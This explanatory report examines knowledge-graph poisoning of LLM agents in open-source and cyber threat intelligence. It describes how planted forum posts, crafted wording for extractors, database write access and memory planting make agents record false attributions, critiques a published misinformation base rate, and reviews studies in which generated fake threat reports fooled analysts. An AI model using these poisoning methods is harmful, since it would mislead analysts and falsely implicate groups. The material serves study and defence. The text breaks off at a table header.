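# Knowledge-graph poisoning and misinformation in open-source intelligence work by LLM agents

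## How LLM agents turn public information into a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities (people, companies, servers, pieces of malware) and named relations between them. Knowledge-graph poisoning is the deliberate placing of false facts in such a graph. Systems that gather intelligence from public sources often keep their findings in a knowledge graph, and many of these systems now run on LLM agents, which are language models that plan steps, call tools such as search engines or databases, read the results and continue until they finish a task. These agents read text that anyone may have written. If a false statement from that text enters the graph, an agent may reason from it months later, even after the original page has disappeared.

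Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence drawn from information that anyone can obtain or buy, gathered to meet a particular need, according to Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a review of 74 studies. The term is unrelated to open-source software. OSINT differs from work on confidential files, such as the Italian anti-mafia case records processed by the extraction system that Varlese, Romano and colleagues built in *Secure-by-Design Re-Engineering of Anti-Mafia Processes and Investigative Workflows*. Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers, their tools and their infrastructure, and much of it comes from open sources such as security companies' blogs, vulnerability databases, forums and social media.

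Cyber threat intelligence analysts often need to find out who runs a given server. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes how they do this. They extract the names of malware, infrastructure and groups from reports and look for overlaps, such as an address range that two phishing campaigns share. They also link domain registrations, certificates and hosting providers in a graph until the combined observations point to a known group.

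In a hypothetical case, a criminal group, A, runs a server, S, that sends commands to computers infected with a malware family called Bracken. A post on a security forum then falsely claims that S belongs to a rival group, B.

### From a forum post to a stored fact

An agent starts by collecting information. Most such agents alternate between written reasoning and tool calls, and each result shapes the next step. Palmieri and colleagues describe agents that, within one workflow, query Shodan and Censys (search engines for devices connected to the internet) and VirusTotal (a malware-scanning service) and send crawlers to dark-web sites. An agent asked who operates S might retrieve three accurate reports and the false post, which is relevant because it names S.

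The next step is extraction, in which a model turns text into triples. A triple is one fact written as subject, relation and object, or (s, p, o). Varlese and colleagues define the task as turning a text T into a set T′ = {(s₁, p₁, o₁), …, (sₙ, pₙ, oₙ)}. Their software splits a document into chunks and recognises entities with a model that they trained on 1,500 hand-labelled samples. It then expands abbreviations by fixed rules, replaces words such as "he" or "the company" with the right name, uses a language model to extract the relations, and validates them before storing them. An error at any of these steps can attach a true statement to the wrong subject.

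For threat reports, *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) includes a prompt that lists useful relations, among them "communicates with", "controls" and "attributed to", and asks for a confidence value between 0 and 1 with every triple. Given the false post, a model would produce (Group B, controls, S), perhaps with a confidence of 0.9. Since the prompt restricts the model to what the text supports, the value can at best reflect how plainly the post states its claim, so a clearly written false post will score well.

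Developers use language models here because, as *ANCHOR* (2026) argues, older rule-based and keyword systems struggle with context and with the intent behind an attacker's behaviour. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) cites an evaluation by Shafee and colleagues in which chatbots sorted security-related tweets with an F1 score of up to 0.94 (F1 combines the share of hits that are correct with the share of relevant items found; 1 is perfect). In the same evaluation, according to Palmieri and colleagues, the chatbots performed about 25% worse than specialised models at recognising named entities, which is the skill used to build the graph. The models in that test are now old, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

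The system then has to decide whether a newly extracted entity is already in the graph. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a platform that collects intelligence on threats to AI agents' tool connections, does this in three tiers. It first looks for an exact match, ignoring case. If there is none, it splits both names into overlapping three-letter pieces and computes their Jaccard similarity J, the number of pieces the names share divided by the number of distinct pieces across the two names. If J is between 0.50 and 0.75, a language model decides whether the names refer to the same entity. Suppose one report calls the malware "Bracken" and another "Brackenload". The first name has five pieces and the second has nine, including those five, so J = 5/9, or about 0.56, and the model decides. If it decides wrongly, the graph can end up with a false fact even though both reports were accurate.

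Server S poses no such difficulty, because its network address is the same string everywhere. That helps the forger. The false claim lands on exactly the node to which the accurate reports have already attached theirs, and the graph now looks like this:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | uses | Bracken | first company report |
| Bracken | communicates with | S | second company report |
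| Group A | controls | S | third company report |
| Group B | controls | S | forum post (false) |

A graph database will store both of the last two rows unless its designers prevent this. People can later see that one of them rests on a single forum post only if the database also keeps its provenance, the record in the right-hand column. Many designs keep it. *Evidence-Grounded Retrieval for Investigation Hunt Lead Generation from CTI Reports* (2026) describes a system that merges each new report into the graph on arrival and stores the source of every item. *TRACE-CTI* (2026) links each stored assertion to the prediction that produced it, and that prediction to the sentence or phrase it came from. Its evaluation compares this with a minimal flat list of extraction outputs, which allows only approximate answers about supporting evidence and cannot directly show which assertions changed between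 versions of the graph.

Finally, someone asks a question and the agent writes a report. If the question is who uses Bracken, the agent can follow the graph's links from Bracken to S and from S to whoever controls it, and conclude that Group B uses Bracken. No source, including the forum post, made that claim. If the report becomes public, another agent may collect it as new evidence.

### Two ways an agent reads the graph

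Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model with the question. GraphRAG first builds a knowledge graph from the documents, then uses the graph to choose what the model reads. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into indexing and reasoning. During indexing, a language model extracts entities and relations from chunks of text and writes descriptions of them. A clustering step then groups closely connected entities into communities, each with a summary. During reasoning, a retriever selects the entities, relations, original chunks and community summaries most relevant to the question, and the model uses them to answer.

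A single false claim may not survive this process. Liang and colleagues found that the indexing model may drop the claim, and that it tends to write the accurate description when a chunk contains both accurate and false text. Retrieval also favours relations attached to well-connected entities, so it may miss a claim that links to a new entity with few connections. In the invented case, this preference would offer little protection because Group B is a known gang with many connections.

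The other way is a direct query, in which the agent calls a tool that runs a formal query against the database and returns the matching rows. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, studied agents that read a graph of software code this way through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A direct query doesn't rank results by similarity to the question. A query for who controls S returns the false row "Group B controls S" along with the true one, and unless it also asks for each row's origin, the model receives no sign that the false row came from a forum post. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that models treat such results as observations to reason from, whereas they might weigh a passage of text as someone's claim.

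Developers differ in how much of the query they leave to the model. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026), which covers Swiss company records, the agent does not write queries itself. One model call classifies the question and restricts the available tools, later calls fill in the arguments, and the back end maps these onto queries that the developers have optimised. *Construction and Natural Language Querying of a Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph* (2026) instead uses a language-model feature built into the database service, so that people who cannot write queries can ask about known software vulnerabilities in plain English. These choices affect whether the right query runs, but not whether the data it returns is true.

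OSINT systems often combine the two styles. A language model fills the graph from public text, as in GraphRAG, and an agent later queries the graph directly. Such a system is vulnerable both to people who can publish text and to people who can write to the database.

### An agent that keeps its findings in a graph database

Shen, Wu and Shen of Tsinghua University described a system of this mixed kind in a 2024 preprint, *LLM-based OSINT Agent with Memory, Knowledge Integration, Tool Application, and Self-Reflection*. According to Palmieri and colleagues, who discuss it as a case study, the system has four main parts. LangChain, a software framework for chaining model calls and tools, handles the planning. A Neo4j database stores people, organisations, domains, vulnerabilities, malware families and threat groups as triples that persist from one session to the next. A session memory carries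 context between tool calls. A self-reflection step compares each draft answer with the accumulated graph before the agent commits to that answer. A crawler brings dark-web pages into the same graph as ordinary web pages.

Extraction runs after every tool call, and the agent uses the half-built graph to decide what to collect next. This is efficient, but an early error can skew the rest of the investigation. Once the agent has recorded that Group B controls S, it has a reason to search for B's other servers and to interpret everything it finds about S on the assumption that B controls it.

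The self-reflection step checks the model's draft against the graph. If the model invents a third group, C, the check has a good chance of catching the error because the graph contains no such group. If the draft instead names B, it matches the graph, and the check appears to confirm a falsehood. Palmieri and colleagues argue more generally that grounding a model in a graph reduces the model's own inventions but amplifies an adversary's. How often either happens in this system is unknown because the preprint reports no figures for the quality of extraction, the accuracy of the graph or the effect of the check.

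### Where false content gets in, and what access it takes

**Public sources.** The attacker needs somewhere to publish that the agent will read, such as a forum, a website or a code repository. Liang and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who can add text to the collection but cannot see the rest of it, the graph, the retriever or the model. This attacker has to guess the relevant relations from the questions users are likely to ask. In the invented case, the attacker needs a forum account and a guess that somebody will ask about S, and the claim must then survive the later stages of processing.

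**Extraction.** The model can introduce errors without an attacker. For example, if it misreads a verb, it can record a report that Group B broke into S as the triple (Group B, controls, S). An attacker can also word a post so that the extractor produces the triple they want, which only requires the ability to publish. Tampering with the extraction software's prompts or code requires access to the systems of the operator or a supplier.

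**The stored graph.** Changing the graph directly requires write access to the database. Insiders could get this easily in the production system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested, because agents' tool connections shared a single database session without separate permissions for each user, so any authenticated session could write. An outsider would have to trick an authenticated user into running a crafted query, or compromise the software that feeds the graph. Credentials cached on cloud machines can make it easier for an outsider to gain an insider's access. An attacker with write access can add nodes and edges or, less noticeably, alter a property of an existing node. If S has a field for its operator, changing the entry from A to B leaves S with its genuine history and one false value. That value bypasses extraction and merging, and any filtering those steps might have done.

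*The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (2024) distinguishes an agent's knowledge, a database that extends what the model learned in training, from its memory, which stores and recalls past interactions. The two overlap in practice. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) points out that agents also turn their own observations into reusable records, so a conclusion drawn from the false post can come back later as the agent's own finding. To plant such a record, an attacker needs either write access to the memory store or a way to show the agent content that it will save by itself, which takes no credentials.

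An agent's memory also makes corrections harder. An operator who deletes the false triple from the graph may leave the conclusion drawn from it in memory, and the Swiss registry agent can answer without querying its graph when the conversation already contains the answer. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that storing everything without evaluation lets errors accumulate, and that an agent reviewing its memory with only its own knowledge risks drifting from the facts.

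### Hallucination, misinformation, poisoning and prompt injection

Each of these can end with an agent reporting that Group B controls S.

| Term | How the false attribution arises | What an attacker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | No source states it; the model produces it while extracting or answering | Nothing |
| Ordinary misinformation | Somebody publishes it, in error or to fool human readers, with no thought of the agent's store | Nothing aimed at the store |
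| Poisoning | Somebody places it so that a store will hold it as knowledge | A false fact |
| Prompt injection | Planted text tells the model to name Group B, whatever the evidence | An instruction |

If a triple's provenance shows no collected passage that supports it, the model probably made it up. Provenance does not separate misinformation from poisoning, because the two differ in the author's purpose and may use identical sentences. Methods that test whether a claim is true, or whether its source deserves trust, work on both, so developers have less need to tell them apart. Purpose does matter for forecasting, because attackers adapt when a filter starts catching their claims, while people who make honest mistakes do not.

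Prompt injection calls for a different filter, one that looks for text addressed to the model. That filter would miss "Group B controls S" because it contains no command. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues define their own attack by contrast with prompt injection, as one in which the agent receives false facts and reasons correctly from them. An attacker could also combine the two by planting an instruction that tells an agent with write access to add the false triple to its own graph.

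Other sources draw these distinctions differently. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) classifies prompt injection as input manipulation, data and memory poisoning as model compromise, and the poisoning of retrieved documents as an attack on systems and privacy. In machine learning generally, "poisoning" often means corrupting a model's training data, which changes the model itself. Graph poisoning instead changes what the model reads and leaves the model unchanged.

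### What an attack success rate measures

Experiments on poisoning usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions or runs in which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Liang and colleagues distinguish two versions. For a set X of target questions, where y is the correct answer to a question, y* the attacker's answer and ŷ the system's:

targeted ASR = (number of questions in X with ŷ = y*) / |X|

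untargeted ASR = (number of questions in X with ŷ ≠ y) / |X|

Suppose a tester asks 50 questions whose correct answer is Group A. The system names Group B 45 times, a third group twice, and Group A three times. The targeted rate is 90% and the untargeted rate is 94%. The untargeted rate also includes mistakes the system would have made with a clean graph, so it means little without a clean run for comparison.

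Neither figure is the probability of an attack in the world. A test starts after the attacker has decided to act and has got the content into place, and it asks only the questions the attacker cares about. The chance that an agent gives a false answer because of an attack is closer to a product:

P(attempt) × P(content in place, given an attempt) × P(someone asks, given content in place) × P(attacker's answer, given the question)

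The ASR estimates the last factor. As a hypothetical example, if attackers target one server in a thousand, the agent collects half of their posts, analysts ask about every server, and the ASR is 95%, then about one server in 2,100 ends up with a false attribution. But if someone is determined to have a particular server attributed to a rival, the first factor is close to one, and the chance of a false attribution rises to nearly one half. An average over all questions therefore understates the risk for contested servers.

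The last factor varies with the type of question asked. With an attacker of moderate skill and questions that pointed directly to the planted claim, the agents tested by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues accepted it in all 269 valid trials. With open-ended questions, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%, depending on the model. Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. Ferrag and colleagues list rates from eight studies in one table, ranging from at least 50% for a form of prompt injection, through 90% for planting text in a retrieval collection, to 100% for a backdoor inside a model, but the attackers in those studies needed different access and had different goals.

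Ordinary misinformation does not require an attack, so the first factor is replaced by the base rate, which is the share of items in a source that are false before any filtering.

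## Measurements of false information in open sources

A developer needs to know the base rate of false information in an agent's sources to estimate how much of it the agent will collect when nobody is attacking it. Palmieri and colleagues write that about 9% of what circulates in professional OSINT communities on Twitter is misinformation, and that an automated collection system inherits that rate before a language model processes anything. Their review grades the evidence as strong.

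The 9% figure comes from *OSINT* (2025), a short paper by Niu, Stillman and Kruspe on tweets about the Russo-Ukrainian war. It is the share of tweets that two ready-made text classifiers together scored as probably false. They called the result preliminary and had no checked facts to compare the scores with, so the true share could be much lower or much higher.

### Which tweets the study covers

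The tweets come from a dataset that Niu, Seeberger and colleagues describe in *A dataset of Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) Tweets about the Russo-Ukrainian war* (2024). They built it by snowball sampling, which means starting from a few relevant accounts and following their links to others. They searched Twitter for posts that combined "OSINT" with the name of Ukraine or Russia in several languages, and kept the accounts that had written, or appeared in, at least ten such posts. After removing large media outlets, government officials and institutions by hand, they downloaded the top-level tweets of the remaining 492 accounts. They applied the same test to those tweets and found another 548 accounts. Only 50 tweets in this new batch combined "OSINT" with a country name, so they stopped. The dataset contains 1,932,832 tweets by 1,040 accounts, from January 2022 to July 2023.

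The label "professional OSINT communities" is too narrow for this group, which includes well-known investigators but also journalists, political scientists, accounts that seem connected to one of the two armies, Japanese news outlets and general news aggregators. One account added hockey and baseball hashtags to its political news. Only about 29% of the tweets contain a search term for either country. The team sorted 1,000 random English posts by hand and judged 346 relevant to events in the war.

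An agent that collects war reports would therefore see a different mix of tweets from the one in the dataset. Even if exactly 9.2% of all the tweets were false, the rate among the war-related third could be anywhere from zero to about 27%, depending on how many of the false tweets were about the war.

The dataset also has gaps that an agent collecting live would not have. The team gathered older tweets after the fact, so they could not reach accounts that Twitter had since suspended or that their owners had deleted or made private. If Twitter suspended some of those accounts for spreading falsehoods, the dataset understates how common falsehoods were on Twitter in 2022. It also leaves out replies, including the threads in which people continue their own posts, so it may contain a false claim without the correction its author posted underneath.

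### How two classifiers produced 9.2%

For the 2025 paper, Niu and colleagues kept about 1.6 million tweets in nine languages. They scored each tweet by averaging the softmax outputs of two classifiers from Hugging Face, one called a COVID-19 misinformation detector and the other a general misinformation classifier. Scores range from 0 ("fake") to 1 ("real"). They found that 65.1% of tweets scored above 0.66, 25.7% between 0.33 and 0.66, and 9.2% below 0.33. They describe the last group as fairly certain to be misinformation.

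The cut-offs divide the scale into thirds. If the scores were real probabilities, the share of false tweets would be between 15% and 49%, not 9.2%, because some tweets in the other two bands would also be false. This range comes from weighting the bands by their size, with a tweet's chance of being false at least 67% in the lowest band, between 34% and 67% in the middle band, and up to 34% in the top band. But a softmax score is often a poor estimate of probability, especially on text unlike the training data, and nobody has tested these two scores on war tweets.

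The 2024 paper gives more reason for doubt. In it, Niu and colleagues ran the same two classifiers separately on the English tweets. The COVID-19 model flagged 207,227 tweets, which they give as 17.5%, while the general model flagged 14,244, or 1.06%. They say they could not determine the accuracy of either model.

At least one of the models did badly, whatever share of the English tweets was false. If 9% were false, the general model caught at most 12% of them. If only 1% were false, the COVID-19 model wrongly flagged at least one in six accurate tweets.

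Averaging the two scores doesn't resolve a disagreement this large. If the COVID-19 model gives a tweet 0.05 and the general model gives it 0.60, the average is 0.325, and the tweet counts as fairly certain misinformation even though the general model rated it more likely real than false. If the models performed in 2025 as they had in 2024, the general model would have classified only about 1% of the English tweets as false. Most of the 9.2% would then have to be tweets on which the models disagreed in this way, or tweets in the other eight languages.

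In 2024 the team found that the tweets the COVID-19 model had flagged were spread over time, users and hashtags in much the same way as the whole dataset. Random flagging would produce this pattern, whereas a detector that picked out false claims would probably flag some accounts and some weeks far more than others. In 2025 the averaged scores did vary, often in step with events in the war. This could mean that more falsehoods circulated at those times, or that the vocabulary changed and the classifiers reacted to the new words.

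### What such classifiers learn

The 2024 paper describes the training data only briefly, as text about COVID-19 for one model and a general "fake news" collection for the other. The team suspected that training on COVID-19 text would make the first model generalise poorly. Neither paper gives an accuracy figure for any of the nine languages.

The developer hodeld describes a similar model in *Anti-Vax-Misinfo-Detector*. It was inspired by a "COVID-19 Misinformation Detector" and trained on English tweets about the pandemic, with labels that healthcare experts had verified. Such labels can teach a model which claims about vaccines are false, but they contain no information about whether a column of tanks has reached a particular town.

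A model trained on general news can also fail by learning writing style instead of factual accuracy. RazakAIhub, in *DistilBERT Fake News Classifier*, reports 99.15% accuracy on test articles but warns that the model has this problem. Its "real" examples were Reuters articles and its "fake" examples were opinion and partisan pieces, so it tends to rate formal, sourced prose as real and casual or sensational prose as fake. The test set was drawn from the same two kinds of writing, so high accuracy on it does not reveal the problem.

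Niu and colleagues used a different general classifier, which may not share the flaw. One tweet in their paper relays a report from the Russian news agency TASS, which quotes the Russian-backed mayor of Nova Kakhovka on the rising water at the dam. In another, written in clipped phrases with map coordinates, the poster argues that an explosion in Dovhen'ke came from an ammonium nitrate tank and was not chlorine gas. If their classifier also relies on style, it would rate the agency report as more credible than the geolocation, whichever was accurate.

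The way the team prepared the text could make this worse. Before each analysis in the 2025 paper, they removed punctuation, digits and stop words (common words such as "the") and reduced the remaining words to their stems. Removing digits deletes the coordinates from the Dovhen'ke tweet. Many standard stop-word lists also include "not", so a tweet that denies the use of chlorine gas might only mention it by the time it reaches the classifier.

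Human checkers would also be unable to verify some of the tweets. One in the dataset puts Russian losses up to 8 April 2023 at 177,680 killed. An outside annotator could confirm that somebody had published that number, but not whether it was right. A study with proper ground truth would need a third label for claims that nobody can yet settle, which may be common in a war.

### From a flagged share to a true share

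Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Two properties of the test matter. Its sensitivity is the share of false tweets that it flags, and its specificity is the share of accurate tweets that it leaves alone. Let p be the true share of false tweets and f the share that the classifier flags. The flagged tweets consist of false ones that it caught and accurate ones that it flagged by mistake:

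f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula works for any classifier that does better than chance. With f = 9.2%, the answer depends almost entirely on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, which Niu and colleagues did not have. The values used for them below are hypothetical.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share of false tweets |
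|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 6.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | below zero |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 16.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 28.3% |

The row shows an impossible negative share because a classifier with a specificity of 0.90 wrongly flags 10% of accurate tweets. It would therefore flag 10% of a collection that contained no misinformation, which is more than the 9.2% observed. Unless the averaged classifier had a specificity above 0.908 on these tweets, its output is compatible with none of them being false. If the classifier was instead cautious and missed most falsehoods, the true share could be three times the published one.

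The correction can mislead when sensitivity and specificity are measured on one set of texts and applied to another. The 2024 paper contains an example in its sorting of tweets by relevance to the war. The team labelled a random sample of English posts by hand, found 34.6% of them relevant, and trained a classifier on that sample. In cross-validation, where a model is repeatedly tested on data held back from its training, the classifier found 89.9% of the relevant posts, and 81.5% of the posts it picked were relevant. Those values imply a specificity of about 0.89. However, the classifier marked only 20.3% of all the English posts as relevant. The formula corrects that figure to 12%, which is further from the hand-labelled 34.6% than the uncorrected figure was.

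Niu and colleagues found errors among both the accepted and the rejected posts and suspected that the training sample was too small for so many topics. Unlike the misinformation classifiers, this classifier had been trained and tested on tweets from the dataset it was sorting, and it only had to identify whether a tweet was about the war, which is much easier than judging whether it is true.

Having trained people check a random sample of tweets would be more reliable than using a classifier. If they checked 1,000 tweets and found 90 false, the estimated base rate would be 9%, with a margin of about two percentage points, plus any uncertainty from claims they couldn't settle. Checking is slow, but the sample doesn't need to grow with the dataset.

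Comparisons between groups of tweets can still be valid when the overall level is wrong, provided the classifiers make mistakes equally often in each group. In the 2025 paper, Niu and colleagues used another ready-made model to sort the tweets by partisanship, and it classified 81.7% as neutral, 8.4% as pro-Russian and 5.9% as pro-Ukrainian. Pro-Russian tweets tended to have the lowest factuality scores and pro-Ukrainian tweets the highest. This may reflect a real difference, but the pro-Ukrainian tweets were also generally positive in tone while the others were negative, so a classifier that responds to tone could produce the same ranking.

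### How the figure changed in a later review

By the time the result reached Palmieri and colleagues, it had lost its qualifications and acquired some new details.

| | Niu and colleagues | Palmieri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1.93 million collected, about 1.6 million used for the analyses | 1.96 million |
| Who posted them | about 1,040 accounts, found through mentions and retweets | 48 professional OSINT communities |
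| Where the 9% comes from | average of two text classifiers | GraphSAGE community detection |
| Standing of the result | preliminary, without ground truth | a base rate with strong evidence |

After scoring the tweets, Niu and colleagues built a network of users and tweets and attached the results of their earlier analyses to the nodes. They then used GraphSAGE, a method that summarises each node and its neighbours as a list of numbers called an embedding, and grouped similar nodes. GraphSAGE did not label tweets as true or false. The groups differed in their misinformation scores, but some difference was to be expected because the features used to make the embeddings came from the same earlier analyses.

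The origin of the number 48 is less clear. In a simpler analysis, the team grouped users with the Leiden algorithm, which finds sets of closely connected nodes. Linking users by mentions produced 95 groups and linking them by retweets produced 68, but in each case only six groups had a substantial number of members. The dataset paper describes a collection of accounts and does not divide them into 48 communities. The number could come from a fuller analysis, published elsewhere, that the 2025 paper refers to. It could also be a mistake, since Palmieri and colleagues coded 48 studies in full for their own review.

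The review's grading of the study is also inconsistent. One table lists the evidence as strong, but in the note to another, the study is marked as having a small or unreleased sample. That note is wrong, because the 2024 team had released nearly two million tweets on GitHub. The study's weakness is in its labels, and releasing more tweets would not fix it.

An agent reading this literature could easily repeat the mistake. It could extract the triple (OSINT communities, have misinformation rate, 9%) from the review and record that recent academic survey as the source. The words "preliminary" and "without ground truth" appear only in the older paper. If the agent traced the provenance no further than the review, the triple would look better supported than it is, even though nobody had deliberately planted false information.

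### From false posts to false edges

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that 9.2% of the edges in a knowledge graph really were false. An agent that answers a question by following three edges needs all three to be true. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − 0.092)³ = 1 − 0.908³ ≈ 25%

With the 6.5% from the first row of the correction table, the chance is about 18%. Either way, an error rate that looks tolerable for single facts is a serious problem for conclusions that combine several.

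However, it is doubtful that errors on different edges are independent. Without that assumption, a 9.2% error rate per edge implies only that between 9.2% and 27.6% of three-edge paths contain a false edge. The share is 9.2% if errors always occur together on the same paths, and 27.6% if no path has more than one. Niu and colleagues report that some communities were more likely to spread misinformation than others, which suggests that errors occur together, if their scores can be trusted that far.

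In a made-up example, a tenth of the edges come from a community whose claims are false half the time, and the rest come from communities with a rate of about 4.7%, so the average is still 9.2%. If every three-step path stays within one community, about 21% of paths contain a false edge, slightly fewer than under independence. But the figure is 87.5% in the bad community and 13% in the others. An agent investigating a subject that the bad community dominates would base most of its three-step conclusions on at least one false premise, and its operator could not tell this from the average.

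About a quarter of the tweets in the dataset are retweets. Sometimes the text around an embedded tweet was identical to the tweet itself, and the embedded tweet had a placeholder date in 1900, which Niu and colleagues took as a possible sign of bots. If 9.2% of tweets are false, two unrelated tweets would both be false 0.85% of the time, but a tweet and its copy would both be false 9.2% of the time. A system that counts the copy as a second source therefore underestimates the risk of error about elevenfold. Copies also distort the base rate. If a hundred accounts repeat one false claim, it counts as a hundred false tweets but might add only one edge to a knowledge graph.

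The share of tweets that are false would not translate directly into the share of false edges in a knowledge graph. Almost 60% of the tweets in the 2025 analysis contained a named entity, so roughly two in five had no entity to which a graph could attach a fact. The software that extracted names also mislabeled Bakhmut, a city, and Wagner, a mercenary company, as people in some tweets. The team did not merge different spellings of the same name, such as "Zelensky" and "Zelenskyi", so a knowledge graph would contain two entries for the same president, with the facts about him split between them.

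If falsehoods increase around major events, as the fluctuating scores suggest, analysts will query the graph most when its newest edges are least reliable, and an eighteen-month average will not show the drop in reliability on those days.

The dataset ends in July 2023 and covers a single platform. Much of the war footage discussed on Twitter first appeared on Telegram or TikTok, so for many claims, a rate for tweets describes a later stage of their spread. Palmieri and colleagues found no study in their collection that tested language models for social media intelligence on Telegram, Reddit or Facebook, and none that did so at scale in several languages. They also note that Twitter restricted access to its data in 2023, which makes such studies difficult to repeat.

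The figure also does not show how much of the false material was planted deliberately. Niu and colleagues use "misinformation" for both honest mistakes and deliberate deception because their models cannot tell the two apart. The figure is even less useful for cyber threat intelligence. The tweets are mostly about the war, politics and general news, and the rate of false information in them does not indicate how often a security forum names the wrong operator of a server.

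## Fake threat reports and the analysts who judged them

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to write fake threat reports, whereas the tweets about Ukraine contained falsehoods that people had posted. The researchers fed some of the model's output to software that builds a knowledge graph, and the software stored the false claims. They also asked ten security professionals to tell generated reports from real ones, and the professionals did no better than chance.

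### Training a small model to write threat reports

The team used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million parameters. Its training data had included little technical security writing, so they trained it further on 1,000 articles from the news site Krebs on Security, 16,000 vulnerability records from 2019 and 2020, and 500 technical reports on advanced persistent threats (groups that break into a network and stay there for a long time). This training took 23 hours. The model could then write a continuation from the opening sentence of a real report.

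These continuations mixed true and false statements. Given a sentence about APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, the model wrote that the group was Russian and based in Moscow, then added a partly accurate account of its methods. For a flaw in a WordPress plugin, it named the right plugin but gave the wrong version and type of attack.

Nobody chose these errors, so someone who wanted server S attributed to Group B would need more control over the text. Ranade and colleagues suggested replacing names or network addresses after generation to make the false claims serve a purpose, but left this for future work.

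### How one sentence changed the graph

The team already had software that turned threat reports into a graph in two steps, neither of which used an LLM. One component found entities in the text and assigned each a type, such as "campaign" or "attack pattern". A neural network then predicted how pairs of entities were related.

Before the attack, the graph held facts from real reports about the SolarWinds hack, a months-long breach at a maker of network-monitoring software. Security experts had seized a domain that the attackers used and turned it into a "killswitch" against them. The generated sentence instead described a killswitch service in which a malicious user clicks an icon to connect a page to a target. From this the software extracted two false triples:

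- (SolarWinds hack, uses, clicks an icon)
- (SolarWinds hack, uses, connect the service)

The team then queried the graph for campaigns that had used "clicks an icon", and it returned the SolarWinds hack. A second query, for the attack patterns used in the SolarWinds hack, returned two from real reports and two from the generated sentence.

The second query is more realistic because an analyst could easily ask it without having seen the fake report. Ranade and colleagues argue that the first would mislead someone researching click-bait, but that person would have to search for the planted entity's exact name, the odd phrase "clicks an icon".

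The extraction software also introduced its own error. The sentence says that a user clicks an icon, but the software recorded this as a technique of the whole campaign. An analyst might notice that this entry looks strange. Ranade and colleagues warn that alerts generated from such a graph could also be wrong.

The demonstration used one sentence and two queries, too few to estimate an attack success rate. It shows that nothing in this pipeline stopped a false report, although some of the same researchers had already worked on a reputation score for incoming intelligence.

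### The test with ten professionals

The participants worked for US defence contractors and had between 2 and 30 years of experience, 15 on average. The team took 56 real texts and used the first sentence of each to generate a fake. They split the 112 texts into two sets, each with 28 real and 28 generated, so that nobody saw both a real text and the fake made from it. Each participant labelled the texts in one set as true or fake, working alone and without a search engine.

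| | Labelled true | Labelled fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 206 | 74 | 280 |
| Generated texts | 220 | 60 | 280 |

Participants accepted 78.6% of the generated texts and 73.6% of the real ones. They were right in 266 of 560 judgments, or 47.5%. Ranade and colleagues also report 36.8% accuracy, which contradicts their own counts. If the judgments were independent, guessing would usually get 46% to 54% right, and the range is probably wider because only ten people made the judgments. The 47.5% falls within that range, so it gives no reason to think experts do worse than chance.

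The 78.6% figure partly reflects how readily the participants answered "true", as well as how good the fakes were. They answered "true" for 76% of all texts, and someone who accepted 76% of texts without reading them would have let through almost as many fakes.

The fakes that participants caught had more language errors than the ones that passed. Fluent texts usually passed, even though most of the fakes combined unrelated products and attack methods. Participants also tended to reject texts that gave little context. They seem to have relied more on the quality of the writing than on whether the technical claims were consistent. Bad grammar is probably a much weaker cue now, since newer models write more fluently than GPT-2.

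The ban on search engines limits what the test can show about analysts at work. An analyst would normally compare a claim with other reports, and a quick search would have shown that APT41 is Chinese. Because the test measured first impressions, it is more relevant to software that stores each report on arrival without checking it against other sources.

Another weakness is that the team labeled every generated text as fake, although they acknowledged that some contained true statements. A participant who called a mostly accurate generated text "true" was therefore marked wrong.

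The team kept the fakes on their own machines and tested them on their own graph, so the study shows that this kind of poisoning is possible but not how often anyone attempts it. The real cases it mentions are only partly similar, because there is no evidence in either that anyone tried to corrupt a knowledge graph. Researchers at the security company McAfee described an attack in which someone uploaded altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, causing detection systems that relied on its data to misclassify the samples. In January 2021, Google found state-backed attackers using fake accounts and blog posts to target security researchers.

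### Later tests of people and of models

Two 2025 studies support the finding that people cannot recognise machine-written threat intelligence by reading it. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025), crowdsourced annotators could not tell generated texts from genuine ones, whether or not they had a background in computer science.

Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, tested 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals on a mix of 50 human-written and 50 generated texts. They generated the fake texts with TinyLlama, a small open model that they trained further on a personal computer with a single graphics card. They gave the model the first few words of a real text, asked for two or three realistic but manipulated sentences, and picked 50 of its most realistic outputs.

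The participants' accuracy averaged 49.95%, with individual scores from about 40% to 61%. They labelled 57% of the generated texts as human-written, and also 57% of the human-written texts, so on average they did no better than guessing. The professionals' scores varied less than the students', but none exceeded 57%.

Pietrzak and colleagues gave the same 100 texts to four language models and to a detector that they had trained for the task.

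| Judge | Human-written texts recognised (of 50) | Generated texts recognised (of 50) | Accuracy |
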